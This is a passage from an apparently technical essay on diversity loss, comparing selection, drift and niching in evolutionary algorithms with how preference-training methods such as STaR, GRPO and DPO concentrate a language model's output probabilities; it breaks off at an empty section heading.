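For 100 candidates, the numerator is 6.13, which gives about 9 generations for tournaments of two and about 3 for tournaments of eight. With tournaments of two, the best candidate's expected share is 2% after one generation, 8% after three, 47% after six and 99% after nine. With tournaments of eight, it is 8% after one generation, 47% after two and 99% after three.

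These times don't depend on how much better the best candidate is, because a tournament uses only the order of the scores. Under proportionate selection, an older method, each candidate's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score, so its expected share changes according to

$$p_{i,t+1} = p_{i,t}\,\frac{f_i}{\bar f_t}$$

where $f_i$ is the score of variant $i$ and $\bar f_t$ is the average score. A variant that scores 50% above its only rival goes from one copy in 200 to half the population in about 13 generations. A variant that scores 1% higher needs more than 500. Goldberg and Deb also worked out a case where the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The takeover time is then roughly $n\ln n - 1$, or about 460 generations for 100 candidates, because the best candidate's advantage shrinks as the rest of the population improves.

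High selection pressure can also come from how an algorithm removes candidates. Genitor, a genetic algorithm of the late 1980s, replaces one candidate at a time and always removes the worst. Goldberg and Deb calculated that copies of the best candidate in Genitor initially multiply by a factor of at least 2.7 per generation, even when parents are chosen without regard to score, and by up to 7.4 when parents are chosen by score. They suggest that Genitor's designer turned to large or multiple populations because of the resulting premature convergence.

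All these calculations leave out mutation and crossover, and they track only expected shares, ignoring chance. Goldberg and Deb therefore treat takeover time as a rough guide to how long a run can last before mutation becomes its main source of new candidates, not as the time needed to solve a problem.

### How many candidates one round discards

Blickle and Thiele proposed a more direct measure, the loss of diversity, which is the share of candidates that leave no copy after one round of selection. Motoki, in *Calculating the Expected Loss of Diversity of Selection Schemes*, restates their estimate for tournaments of size $s$:

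$$D(s) \approx s^{-1/(s-1)} - s^{-s/(s-1)}$$

This gives 25% for tournaments of two and 65% for tournaments of eight. In tournaments of two, each candidate in the bottom half of the ranking can expect less than one copy, and the bottom half's share of the population drops from 50% to 25%. This drop of 25 percentage points is the estimated loss.

Motoki shows that the estimate is too low because it treats expected numbers of copies as actual numbers. A candidate with an expected count of one copy often gets none. In a population of 100 with tournaments of two, even the best candidate has a 13% chance of leaving no copy. Motoki's exact calculation for large populations gives a loss of about 43% of candidates with tournaments of two and 69% with tournaments of eight.

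A tournament size of one ignores the scores but still loses about 37% of candidates, so much of the loss under weak selection would happen without selection. But the measure counts individual candidates, so it overstates the loss of variety when close relatives of a discarded candidate remain.

### Loss by chance

The random change in the shares of equally good variants is called drift. Suppose every candidate has the same score, and each of the $N$ places in the next population goes to a copy of a randomly drawn member. Let $p_i$ be the share of variant $i$, and let $H$ be the chance that two random picks from the population are different variants, where the same member may come up twice:

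$$H = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

Geneticists call this the expected heterozygosity. To see how it changes, make two picks from the next population. With probability $1/N$ both picks are the same member, so they match. Otherwise they are two members that copied independently drawn parents, and those parents differ with probability $H_t$. The average value of $H$ in the next generation is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[H_{t+1}] = \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)H_t$$

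$H$ halves on average every 69 generations with 100 candidates, and every six or seven with 10. Drift doesn't change the expected share of any variant. But in any single run the shares fluctuate until one variant makes up the whole population, and without mutation the others cannot return. A variant's chance of taking over equals its starting share.

Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, measured chance loss of diversity by giving every candidate the same score and switching off mutation and crossover. Under roulette-wheel selection, which draws each parent independently, populations of 100, 200 and 400 became uniform after an average of 205, 394 and 818 generations, or about twice the population size. Populations of 100 that began with two variants took about 130 generations.

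Drift also depends on how the algorithm draws its sample. Stochastic universal sampling puts evenly spaced markers around the roulette wheel and spins it once, so candidates with equal scores get one copy each. None of Gulayeva and colleagues' populations became uniform under this method, even after 100,000 generations. The method removes drift among candidates with equal scores but doesn't stop a better-scoring candidate from taking over.

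### Premature convergence

*The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2018) defines premature convergence as the collapse of a population into identical or very similar candidates before it has properly explored the possible solutions. Selection can contribute by multiplying the current leader, and drift by removing alternatives that are just as good. Mutation may be too rare or too small to bring those alternatives back.

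Selection can also remove good features by accident. If a candidate with an excellent first half and a poor second half takes over the population, the poor half spreads with it. Goldberg and Deb attribute such errors to chance associations or bad luck, and note that features with a small effect on the score are the most vulnerable.

Mutation can restore a lost feature, but how long this takes depends on how many parts must change together. With strings of 100 bits and a 1% chance of flipping each bit, about one offspring in 270 differs from its parent in one particular bit and nowhere else. If two particular bits must change at once, because either change alone lowers the score, about one offspring in 27,000 has exactly those two changes. Each additional bit makes the wait roughly 100 times longer.

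Weakening selection is an obvious remedy, but it has two drawbacks. Goldberg and Deb judged that selection slow enough to avoid most errors would probably be too slow to be practical, though they thought it made some sense to start slowly and raise the pressure later. Weak selection also gives drift more time to act. Gulayeva and colleagues warn that under low pressure, drift alone can cause premature convergence because the scores have little influence on which candidates survive.

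### Fitness sharing

Niching methods leave selection in place but limit the competition between unlike candidates, so that several groups can survive together. Goldberg and Richardson introduced one of the best known, fitness sharing, in 1987. It divides each candidate's score by a measure of how crowded its surroundings are. Oliveto, Sudholt and Zarges (2019), in *On the benefits and risks of using fitness sharing for multimodal optimisation*, give the standard form:

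$$f'(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\sum_{y\in P}\mathrm{sh}(x,y)}, \qquad \mathrm{sh}(x,y)=\max\left\{0,\;1-\left(\frac{d(x,y)}{R}\right)^{\alpha}\right\}$$

Here $P$ is the population, $d$ is a distance between candidates, and $R$ is the niche radius, beyond which two candidates do not affect each other's scores. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how the effect fades with distance and is usually 1. With that value, an identical copy adds 1 to the sum, a candidate at half the radius adds 0.5, and one outside the radius adds nothing. The sum includes the candidate itself, so a candidate with no neighbors keeps its full score.

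Take 100 candidates on two peaks, one with a score of 1 and the other with a score of 0.8, and suppose the peaks are farther apart than $R$. If 80 candidates are on the higher peak and 20 on the lower, their shared scores are $1/80 = 0.0125$ and $0.8/20 = 0.04$. Candidates on the lower peak now have the advantage. The two shared scores are equal when

$$\frac{1}{n_1} = \frac{0.8}{n_2}, \qquad n_1+n_2=100$$

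which puts about 56 candidates on the higher peak and 44 on the lower. Under proportionate selection the expected numbers reach this balance in a single generation from any starting mix that includes both peaks, because the number of candidates on a peak cancels out of its total shared score. Without sharing, an even split would become 99 to 1 in about 20 generations.

Sharing also counteracts drift. The number of candidates on each peak still varies by about five either way from one generation to the next, but each new draw centers on the same balance, so chance deviations don't accumulate. This protection is weaker with many peaks. If 100 candidates are spread over 50 equal peaks, each peak has about two, and sampling can easily leave a peak with none.

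Clearing is similar to sharing but stricter, since only the best few candidates within each radius keep their scores. Hughes (2016) notes in *Investigating the effects Diversity Mechanisms have on Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic Environments* that sharing ideally distributes candidates across peaks in proportion to the peaks' height, while clearing distributes them evenly.

### Crowding, speciation and archives

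Crowding changes which candidate an offspring replaces. In De Jong's original 1975 version, the offspring replaces the most similar member of a small random sample of the population. A later version, deterministic crowding, relies on offspring usually resembling their parents. Each offspring competes only with its most similar parent and replaces it if it scores better (or, in some versions, equally well). A high-scoring candidate on one peak therefore cannot replace a candidate on another. But crowding doesn't balance the number of candidates on each peak, so a peak that starts with few tends to keep few.

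Speciation divides the population into groups of similar candidates and restricts competition, and often mating, to members of the same group. A well-known example is NEAT (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002), which evolves both the structure and the weights of neural networks. NEAT puts a network into an existing species if its structure is close enough to that of a representative member, and otherwise starts a new species. It then divides each network's score by the size of its species. A network with a new structure usually scores poorly until its weights have adjusted, and speciation protects it from direct competition with older designs in the meantime.

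MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015, stores candidates in an archive. The designer first chooses a few features that describe a solution apart from its quality. For a walking robot, the score might be speed and the features might be how much of the time each leg touches the ground. The algorithm divides the range of each feature into intervals, which produces a grid of cells, and each cell keeps the best candidate found so far with that combination of features. A new candidate, made by changing one from the archive, competes only with the occupant of its own cell. (Novelty search, a related method, rewards candidates for being different and can ignore the score altogether.)

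Drift cannot empty a cell, because only a higher-scoring candidate can replace the one in it. But if scores are noisy, a candidate with one lucky score can hold its cell for a long time. The archive also preserves only the kinds of variety that its features describe, and the number of cells grows quickly with the number of features. With ten intervals per feature, three features make 1,000 cells and six make a million.

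### When these methods keep two peaks

Whether a niching method works can depend heavily on its details. *Theoretical analysis of diversity mechanisms for global exploration* (Friedrich, Oliveto, Sudholt and Witt, 2008; journal version 2009) compared several methods on a problem called TwoMax. A candidate is a string of $n$ bits, and its score is the number of ones or the number of zeros, whichever is larger. The two peaks are the string of all ones and the string of all zeros, which both score $n$ and differ in every bit.

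Finding either peak is easy, since any change toward the nearer one raises the score, but having both in the population at once is difficult. In the basic algorithm, each step copies a randomly chosen parent, flips each bit with probability $1/n$, and replaces the worst candidate with the offspring unless the offspring is worse. Selection pressure is fairly low because parents are chosen without regard to score, yet the population almost always loses one of the two groups.

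Sudholt explains why. With strings of 100 bits, about 37% of offspring are exact copies of their parent. Once one candidate reaches a peak, its copies replace lower-scoring candidates and usually fill the population before the other group reaches its own peak. After that, the algorithm can reach the other peak only by flipping all 100 bits at once, which has a probability of $10^{-200}$, or by passing through lower-scoring strings, which it rejects.

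Forbidding identical strings does not solve this. There are 100 different strings with 99 zeros and a single one, each scoring 99, so a small population can fill up with near-copies without containing any duplicates. Forbidding equal scores also fails. A string with 90 ones and a string with 90 zeros have the same score, so the rule makes candidates from opposite groups replace each other.

Deterministic crowding usually finds both peaks of TwoMax. Each member of the starting population begins a separate line of descent, which is equally likely to climb to either peak, so the method fails only if every line reaches the same one. With a population of $\mu$, the chance of success is at least $1-2^{-\mu+1}$, which is 94% for five members and more than 99.999% for twenty. On TwoMax, however, deterministic crowding differs little from running several separate searches.

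A small change to crowding can undo this success. In probabilistic crowding, either the parent or the offspring survives, each with a probability proportional to its score. *Runtime Analysis of Probabilistic Crowding and Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation* (2018) shows that this method has an exponentially small chance of finding both peaks. Parent and offspring have nearly the same score, so each survives with a probability close to one half, and the population's scores barely improve.

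Friedrich and his coauthors proved that fitness sharing always finds both peaks with two or more candidates. They used an unusual version that compares whole populations and keeps the one with the highest total shared score. Oliveto and colleagues studied the usual version, which ranks individual candidates. They showed that this version fails more than half the time with a population of two but always succeeds with three or more, in an expected time on the order of $\mu n\log n$ steps.

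A small calculation shows where the difference comes from. Take strings of 100 bits, let the distance between two strings be the difference in their number of ones, and set $R=50$. Suppose every candidate is the all-zeros string and a new offspring contains a single one:

| Population before the offspring | Shared score of each all-zeros string | Shared score of the offspring |
|---|---|---|
| Two all-zeros strings | $100/2.98 = 33.56$ | $99/2.96 = 33.45$ |
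| Three all-zeros strings | $100/3.98 = 25.126$ | $99/3.94 = 25.127$ |

The algorithm rejects the offspring when there are two candidates, but with three, the peak is crowded enough that the offspring scores slightly higher and replaces a copy of the better string. Repeated small steps like this move one candidate down the slope and up the other side.

The table below compares the results. "Almost never" means that the chance of success approaches zero as the strings get longer, even over runs far too long to carry out.

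| Method | Finds both peaks? | Population size |
|---|---|---|
| No niching | Almost never | Much smaller than $n/\log n$ |
| No identical strings | Almost never | Much smaller than $\sqrt n$ |
| No equal scores | Almost never | Up to any fixed power of $n$ |
| Probabilistic crowding | Almost never | Any |
| Deterministic crowding | With probability at least $1-2^{-\mu+1}$ | Up to any fixed power of $n$ |
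| Sharing, comparing whole populations | Always | 2 or more |
| Sharing, comparing individuals | Always | 3 or more |

These proofs cover only one simple problem with two equal peaks and an algorithm that makes one offspring at a time by mutation alone, so they do not show which method is best in general. Covantes Osuna and Sudholt describe that question as open in *Empirical Analysis of Diversity-preserving Mechanisms on Example Landscapes for Multimodal Optimisation* and compare nine common methods experimentally on a wider range of problems.

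### Problems with several objectives

Some problems have conflicting objectives, such as minimizing a bridge's cost and maximizing its strength. One candidate *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The usual goal is to find the Pareto front, the set of best possible trade-offs, which no other candidate dominates. Discarding dominated candidates may not be enough to find this set.

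Dang and colleagues proved that selection by dominance alone can fail badly. *EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), which applies evolutionary methods to language models, reports their result for a test problem with two objectives. Algorithms that rely only on dominance need time exponential in the problem size, while three widely used algorithms that also use other information to choose among candidates need only quadratic time. NSGA-II favors candidates whose scores are far from those of their neighbors. NSGA-III spreads candidates along a fixed set of directions, and SMS-EMOA measures how much each candidate adds to the region of scores that the population dominates.

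*Illustrating the Efficiency of Popular Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms Using Runtime Analysis* (2024) illustrates the danger of discarding dominated candidates with a simple example. A 100-bit string with $k$ ones scores $k$ on the first objective and $100-k$ on the second, except that the all-zeros string scores 101 and 100, and the all-ones string scores 100 and 101. These two strings dominate all the others, but neither dominates the other.

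Suppose an algorithm keeps only candidates that no other candidate dominates. As soon as it finds the all-zeros string, it discards everything else, including strings that are one bit away from all ones. It must then flip all 100 bits at once to find the second solution, the all-ones string. Popular algorithms instead sort candidates into layers and fill the remaining places from the second layer, so some of those strings can survive. Because the second layer survives, these algorithms find both solutions far faster.

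### What niching costs

Every niching method needs some way to decide which candidates are alike, even if it is only descent from the same parent. Distances can compare either the strings or the solutions they encode. Two 100-bit strings with fifty ones each can differ in every position, yet each is equally far from both peaks of TwoMax. The proofs for fitness sharing use a distance based on the number of ones, which requires knowing how the problem is built. Oliveto and colleagues found similar behavior in experiments that counted differing bits. However, a poor distance could group unlike solutions together or separate solutions that are really the same.

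Fitness sharing also needs a niche radius $R$. For TwoMax, $R=n/2$ is the smallest value that distinguishes the two slopes, but choosing it requires knowing how far apart the peaks are. Too large a radius favors the higher peak. In the earlier example with peaks of height 1 and 0.8, if $R$ is twice the distance between the peaks, candidates on different peaks add 0.5 to each other's sums, and the balance moves from 56 and 44 candidates to 67 and 33. At five times the distance, they add 0.8, and no candidates remain on the lower peak. If the radius is too small, candidates on the same slope no longer count as neighbors, so the population can spread over one peak without any pressure to explore another.

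Niching also leaves fewer candidates near the best solution found so far. In the balanced example, 44 of the 100 candidates stay on a peak that is 20% lower. This is worthwhile if the lower peak is useful in itself or might lead to something better, but otherwise it slows the search. Sharing can even favor a slightly worse candidate over another copy of the best one, as in the TwoMax calculation.

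The amount of extra computing depends on the version. With 20 parents and 20 offspring, ordinary sharing needs at most a few hundred new distances per generation, while comparing whole populations would require choosing among about 138 billion sets of 20 survivors. Eiben and Schoenauer estimate that scoring takes up 99% of the computing in most real applications, so the distances in ordinary sharing add little unless each one takes a lot of computing.

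Producing many offspring at once can also cause sharing to fail. If several appear in the same area, they lower one another's shared scores, and selection can remove all of them at once, along with their parent. In Oliveto and colleagues' experiments on TwoMax, sharing succeeded when the number of offspring per generation was less than about half the population size, and almost always failed when it equaled or exceeded the population size.

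## A language model's output distribution as an evolving population

For a single prompt, each response can be treated as a variant in a population, with its probability under the policy as its share. Some training methods then follow the equations of the previous section exactly, while others depart from them in ways that affect diversity. The comparison narrows the question about on-policy emphasis to whether training favors whichever of two equally good answers the policy already gives more often.

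| Evolutionary algorithm | Preference training | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Response | The policy samples each response afresh and does not store it |
| Population | Policy | Probabilities act as shares in an infinitely large population |
| Fitness | Reward | Close, since both score one candidate at a time |
| Tournament | Taking the best of N samples as the preferred response | Close for the winner, but a tournament does not also push the worst candidate down |
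| Generation | The time between two copyings of the trained weights into the generator | Loose, since the weights may change many times in between |
| Immigration | Off-policy data | Close, since both bring in candidates from outside |

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, study a training loop that matches an evolutionary algorithm almost perfectly. In each round the model writes $K$ responses, a rater picks one, and the next model reproduces the distribution of the picks. The rater's chance of picking a response is proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward plus some random variation in taste. With two responses and no such variation, this is the Bradley–Terry model. As $K$ grows, the update approaches

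$$p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y)\,\frac{Q(y)}{\bar Q_t}$$

where $Q(y)$ is the average of $e^{r}$ over raters' tastes and $\bar Q_t$ is its average under the current policy. This is proportionate selection with $Q$ as the fitness. Every answer below the best eventually disappears, and answers that tie for best keep their starting ratio.

Immigration, here the addition of unfiltered reference data to each round's training data, can keep a worse answer from dying out. Suppose the reference data contain two answers equally often, and one has twice the $Q$ of the other. Without immigration, the worse answer dies out. If reference data make up 10% of each round's training data, the worse answer's share settles at about 9.5% in the limit of large $K$, although the reference data supply only 5%. For finite $K$, Zhao and colleagues' proof that the loop settles down requires the reference share to exceed $1-1/K$,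 so reference data must make up more than half of the training data even when raters compare just two responses.

### The replicator equation

Most preference training adjusts a model by gradient steps rather than refitting it from scratch. We can see how this changes the shares by considering one prompt and a table that lists a separate probability $p_i$ for every possible response. Response $i$ has reward $f_i$, and the average reward is $\bar f = \sum_i p_i f_i$. A policy gradient method searches for the small change $v$ in the probabilities that raises $\bar f$ the most for its size.

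The result depends on how one measures the size of a change to the policy. The Shahshahani metric, which comes from population genetics, uses $\sum_i v_i^2/p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ and $v_i$ is the change in that probability. Moving a 1% answer by one percentage point counts 50 times as much as moving a 50% answer by one point. For small steps, this quantity is about twice the KL divergence between the old and new policies. A gradient taken with this metric is called a natural gradient.

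The changes must add up to zero because the probabilities add up to one. Maximizing $\sum_i f_i v_i$ for a fixed size gives $v_i$ proportional to $p_i(f_i - c)$ for some constant $c$, and the changes add up to zero only if $c=\bar f$. In continuous time,

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(f_i - \bar f)$$

This is the replicator equation. An answer's share grows in proportion to that share times its advantage over the average. Proportionate selection has the same form, except that it also divides the change by $\bar f$. For two answers $a$ and $b$, the average cancels:

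$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_a}{p_b} = f_a - f_b$$

Equally good answers therefore keep their ratio, while any lasting difference in score makes the ratio grow without limit. Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn describe such unlimited growth in a blog post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*. In their toy example, a model completes a sentence with "wedding" for a reward of 1 or "party" for a reward of 0.5, and PPO keeps raising the score of "wedding" forever. They blame fluctuations in PPO's estimate of the average reward, which some commenters dispute. The commenters seem to be right, since the replicator equation uses the exact average and still drives "party" toward zero. (Turner later came to think that RLHF was less responsible for mode collapse in language models than he had assumed.)

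Ordinary policy gradients do not use the Shahshahani metric. They adjust the logits, the raw scores $z_i$ from which the model computes its probabilities, and the average change in $z_i$ is proportional to $p_i(f_i-\bar f)$. The extra factor $p_i$ matters a great deal. For two equally good answers with reward $f$,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_a}{p_b} = (p_a - p_b)(f-\bar f)$$

As long as the policy still gives some worse answers, $f$ is above $\bar f$ and the ratio of the more common good answer to the less common one rises. Suppose two correct answers have 60% and 20%, and a wrong answer has the other 20%. When the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, the ratio between the correct answers has risen from 3 to 1 to about 10 to 1. When the wrong answer reaches 0.1%, the ratio is about 31 to 1. Under the replicator equation, the ratio stays at 3 to 1.

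*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of update "self-enforcing" and shows that both GRPO and REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, produce it when they train a table of logits. (The results on dominance in the previous section are by a different Dang.) A neural network follows neither equation exactly because its weights affect many responses at once. Whether common good answers gain can therefore depend on an assumption about geometry that is unrelated to the reward.

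### Do common answers gain on rare ones?

When two answers are equally good, the more common one may gain share, which biologists call positive frequency dependence. Their ratio may also stay the same apart from chance, or the rarer one may gain share, as in fitness sharing, where crowding lowers a candidate's score.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, place one training method in each category. They use the replicator equation but let an answer's score depend on the current policy. Under their Diversity Decay Theorem, without a strong term rewarding diversity, one correct answer takes over with STaR, the probabilities of the correct answers drift with GRPO, and the correct answers become equally likely with DPO. The theorem covers only these three methods, not training on a single reward in general.

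STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner, samples solutions to a problem, keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes the model on them. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar give each correct answer a score equal to its share of the correct probability, $p_a/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the total probability of all correct answers. Wrong answers score zero. Two correct answers then follow

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_a}{p_b} = \frac{p_a-p_b}{\rho}$$

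If only two correct answers remain, at 60% and 40%, the more likely one reaches 99% in about 43 steps at the step size used in the paper's experiments. A small entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability, does not prevent one answer from dominating. The bonus subtracts $\varepsilon\log(p_a/p_b)$ from the right-hand side, where $\varepsilon$ is its weight. With two answers, a weight below 0.5 cannot hold them at 50% each, and at a weight of 0.1 one answer ends up about 22,000 times as likely as the other.

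However, the paper defines this score rather than deriving it from STaR's training loss. The score includes an answer's frequency, so frequency is counted twice, because the replicator equation already multiplies by $p_a$. If the model instead fits the filtered samples exactly, as in the loop that Zhao and colleagues study, two correct answers in a 4 to 1 ratio keep that ratio. An ordinary gradient step on the logits has an effect between these two cases. It favors the more common correct answer, but only while wrong answers remain. So training on a model's own filtered samples need not make one correct answer displace the others, at least when there are enough samples to ignore chance.

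GRPO gives every correct answer in a group the same advantage, so under the replicator equation two correct answers keep their ratio. If chance changes that ratio, nothing restores it, so the theorem predicts drift. This neutrality also depends on the natural geometry. With ordinary gradient steps on the logits, GRPO's average update follows the same path as in the example above, where a ratio of 3 to 1 grew to 31 to 1.

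The DPO result is the most surprising, because it has rare preferred answers gaining. The paper gives a preferred answer the score

$$1-\sigma\big(\beta(\log p_a-\ell)\big)$$

where $\ell$ is a fixed reference level. The score falls as the answer becomes more likely. With $\beta=1$ and $\ell=\log 0.2$, an answer at 40% scores 0.33 and one at 10% scores 0.67, so the rarer answer catches up. But this equalizes wordings and not ideas. If one idea has ten good wordings and another has two, equal shares for all twelve give the first idea 83% of the probability.

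Real DPO may not equalize answers at all. The analysis uses the same level $\ell$ for every answer, while the DPO loss compares each response with its own probability under the reference model. If each answer has its own level, the same formula pulls two equally good answers back toward the ratio they had in the reference model. An answer that started out rare would regain probability it had lost, but would not become common.

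Nobody appears to have proved where WPO belongs, but its preferred-side weight probably favors common answers. Suppose two one-token answers are preferred equally often in a fixed dataset, and the policy gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. At the start of training, DPO pushes both up about equally. The WPO weight makes the push on the common answer four times as strong as the push on the rare one, although length normalization shrinks this difference for long responses.

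| Equally good answers | Method | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The common one gains | STaR, with a score equal to the answer's share of correct probability | Proved by Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar for that score |
| The common one gains | REINFORCE and GRPO on a table of logits, while wrong answers remain | Proved by Dang and colleagues for the average update |
| The common one gains | WPO's preferred-side weight | Inferred from the weight |
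| Shares stay the same | Exact refitting to a model's filtered samples | Proved by Zhao and colleagues |
| Shares stay the same, apart from chance | GRPO in the natural geometry | Proved by Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar |
| The rare one gains | DPO with one reference level for all answers | Proved by Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar |
| The one that has lost ground since the start gains | DPO with a reference level for each answer | Inferred from the loss |

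Training on the policy's own samples thus appears in two of these categories. Sampling alone gives common answers more updates, but under the replicator equation these extra updates only keep their share constant. Their share grows on average only if the method counts their frequency a second time, through the score, a weight or the geometry of the gradient step.

### Chance loss in small batches

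Neutral methods can still lose answers because each update uses a finite batch. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar add this noise to the replicator equation:

$$dp_i = F_i\,dt + \sqrt{\frac{\eta\,p_i(1-p_i)}{B}}\;dZ_i$$

$F_i$ is the average change from selection, $B$ is the batch size and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Each $Z_i$ is a random walk in continuous time, and the walks for different answers are correlated so that the probabilities always add up to one. The paper's main text leaves out $\eta$, but the appendix shows that it should be included, and it makes a large difference.

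The discrete version is easier to follow. Suppose two answers are equally good, so that selection has no effect. The policy samples $B$ answers, of which $N$ are answer A, and moves part of the way toward the batch's proportions:

$$p' = p+\eta\left(\frac{N}{B}-p\right)$$

If A starts at 50% and the batch size is 8, only 27% of batches contain exactly four of each answer. If a batch contains five A's, a learning rate of 1 raises A to 62.5%, while a rate of 0.1 raises it to 51.25%. The next batch is sampled from the new policy, so A's probability has no tendency to return to 50%.

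A rare answer is more likely to be lost. An answer with a 5% share is missing from 66% of batches of eight. With a learning rate of 1, one such batch eliminates it. With a rate of 0.1, the same batch lowers its share only to 4.5%, and the answer can recover when it appears in later batches. A single copy in a batch of eight would raise a 5% share to 5.75%.

Let $H$ again be the chance that two random picks are different answers. In this model its average value changes according to

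$$\mathbb{E}[H_{t+1}] = \left(1-\frac{\eta^2}{B}\right)H_t$$

This is the drift formula from the previous section with a population size of $B/\eta^2$. With a batch size of 8 and a learning rate of 0.1, the model loses diversity at the same rate as a population of 800 in which every generation replaces the last. The table gives the number of updates after which $H$ has halved on average.

| Learning rate | Batch of 8 | Batch of 64 |
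|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 44 |
| 0.1 | 554 | 4,436 |
| 0.01 | about 55,000 | about 444,000 |

Cutting the learning rate $\eta$ by a factor of ten makes the loss of diversity per update a hundred times smaller. But training then needs about ten times as many updates to make the same progress on the reward, so the total loss over those updates is only ten times smaller. Here $\eta$ is the fraction of the gap between policy and batch that one update closes. It is not the learning rate that developers set in an optimizer, so these numbers do not predict how long a training run can last.

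The noise model also differs from GRPO in that it keeps adding noise when every answer is correct. GRPO makes no update if all rewards in a group are equal, so the policy should drift much more slowly than the noise model implies on prompts it nearly always gets right. It should drift most on prompts with a steady mix of right and wrong answers.

### What the simulations tested

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar tested their theorem on a list of twelve possible answers, without a language model. Eight answers were correct and came from three strategies, two with three answers each and one with two. The other four were wrong. Most runs lasted 5,000 steps, and the results cover five random seeds.

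STaR collapsed onto one answer almost immediately. DPO soon spread its probability about evenly over the three correct strategies. GRPO drifted. With batches of 16, it took a median of about 4,700 steps for one answer to reach 75% and its strategy to reach 90%. With batches of 64, this had not happened by the end of the run, and that difference fits the theory.

The tests of STaR and DPO are less informative because their scores largely guarantee the results. In the simulated replicator equation, STaR scores a correct answer by its share of the correct answers in the batch, which directly rewards common answers. DPO scores it by the negative logarithm of its share of the batch, which directly rewards rare answers.

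The experimenters also ran versions closer to the actual algorithms, which sampled answers and took gradient steps on logits. STaR behaved almost exactly as predicted. DPO reached an even spread at about the predicted time, but its individual steps often pointed in quite different directions from the theory's. These runs are a somewhat better test of the theory, although the experimenters chose the step sizes to match it as closely as possible.

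The source of GRPO's drift is unclear. The replicator version, as described, scores every correct answer at exactly 1 and has no random term, so the drift presumably comes from the version that samples groups and updates logits. Common answers also gain on average in that version, so some of the apparent drift may be selection.

### Collapse onto a single answer

Dang and colleagues make a stronger claim about a similar table, in which several answers earn a reward of 1, a single bad answer earns 0, and there is no KL penalty. By their theorem, if the step size is small enough, both REINFORCE and GRPO almost surely (with probability 1) end up giving one good answer a probability approaching 1.

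Part of the reason is the extra factor $p_i$ in the average update, which favors common answers while the bad one remains. The other part is chance. Basic REINFORCE does not subtract an average reward, so it reinforces whichever good answer is sampled, even when there is nothing left to learn. If two good answers have a probability of 50% each and the step size is 0.1, a single sample raises one of them to 52.5%, making it slightly more likely to be sampled again.

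However, one step of the proof requires the odds against the leading answer to fall on average with every update, which is not always true. Suppose only two good answers remain, at 80% and 20%, and the step size is 0.1. REINFORCE increases the leader's logit advantage by 0.04 with 80% probability and reduces it by 0.16 with 20% probability. On average, the advantage doesn't change, and the odds against the leader rise from 0.250 to 0.251.

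A trailing answer can therefore still overtake the leader in this case. But a policy that puts nearly all its probability on one answer rarely samples another, so it changes very slowly there and spends nearly all its time near one answer or the other. Samples taken late in training would usually all give the same answer, which is a practical concern for diversity even though another answer might later replace it.

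For GRPO, the proof bounds the size of the random updates only for groups with both right and wrong answers. These groups become rare as the bad answer disappears, so collapse could take far longer than any real training run. The theorem does not estimate how long collapse takes for either method.

### Pushing dispreferred answers down

Selection in an evolutionary algorithm usually removes a bad candidate by not copying it. DPO and GRPO also directly lower the probability of bad responses. As in the earlier three-token example, the effect on diversity depends on how likely those responses were before the update.

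Suppose a gradient step lowers the log-probability of one output $j$ and raises no other output directly. The logit of every other output $i$ then increases by $\eta p_i$, so the likeliest output gains the most. The ratio between two outputs that the step did not target changes by

$$\Delta\log\frac{p_i}{p_k}=\eta\,(p_i-p_k)$$

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) found that during off-policy DPO, the preferred and dispreferred responses could both lose probability while the model's most likely output gained it. They call this the squeezing effect. It is another case of positive frequency dependence, caused here by the penalty on the dispreferred response.

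On-policy sampling can cancel the squeeze. If the outputs that training pushes down come from a distribution $\mu$, the average change in logit $i$ is

$$\Delta z_i=\eta\,(p_i-\mu_i)$$

If the penalized outputs are sampled from the policy itself, without regard to quality, then $\mu_i=p_i$ and the average change is zero. Suppose instead that three outputs have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and an outside dataset penalizes all three equally often. A total step of size 1 changes the probabilities to about 80%, 14% and 6%. The policy becomes more concentrated even though the dataset doesn't mark any output as worse than the others.

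In real preference data, labelers mark some outputs as worse more often than others. With on-policy samples, a common mistake therefore has $\mu_i$ above $p_i$ and loses probability, and any remaining average push comes from the labels. With off-policy samples, part of the push comes from the mismatch between the dataset and the policy. This is one reason on-policy emphasis could protect diversity, and it supports weighting pairs by the likelihood of their dispreferred response.

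Only some DPO pairs cause the squeeze. It appears in models that generate text token by token, after prefixes that only the dispreferred response contains. It does not appear in a model that has a separate logit for each whole response, because there a DPO step raises the preferred response's logit, lowers the dispreferred response's logit by the same amount, and leaves the probability ratios between all other responses unchanged.

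Ren and Sutherland proposed a remedy that fits this explanation. Before running DPO, they fine-tuned the model on both the preferred and the dispreferred responses. This makes the dispreferred responses more likely at first, so when DPO later lowers their probability, it squeezes the rest of the distribution less.

In the DPO equations of Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, training pushes rare wrong answers down more strongly than common ones, because the score depends on an answer's probability in the same way for wrong answers as for preferred ones. The most common wrong answer may therefore be the hardest to remove. Without an entropy bonus, wrong answers become less varied as they disappear. A weight that emphasizes common wrong answers would counteract this.

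### Where the comparison breaks down

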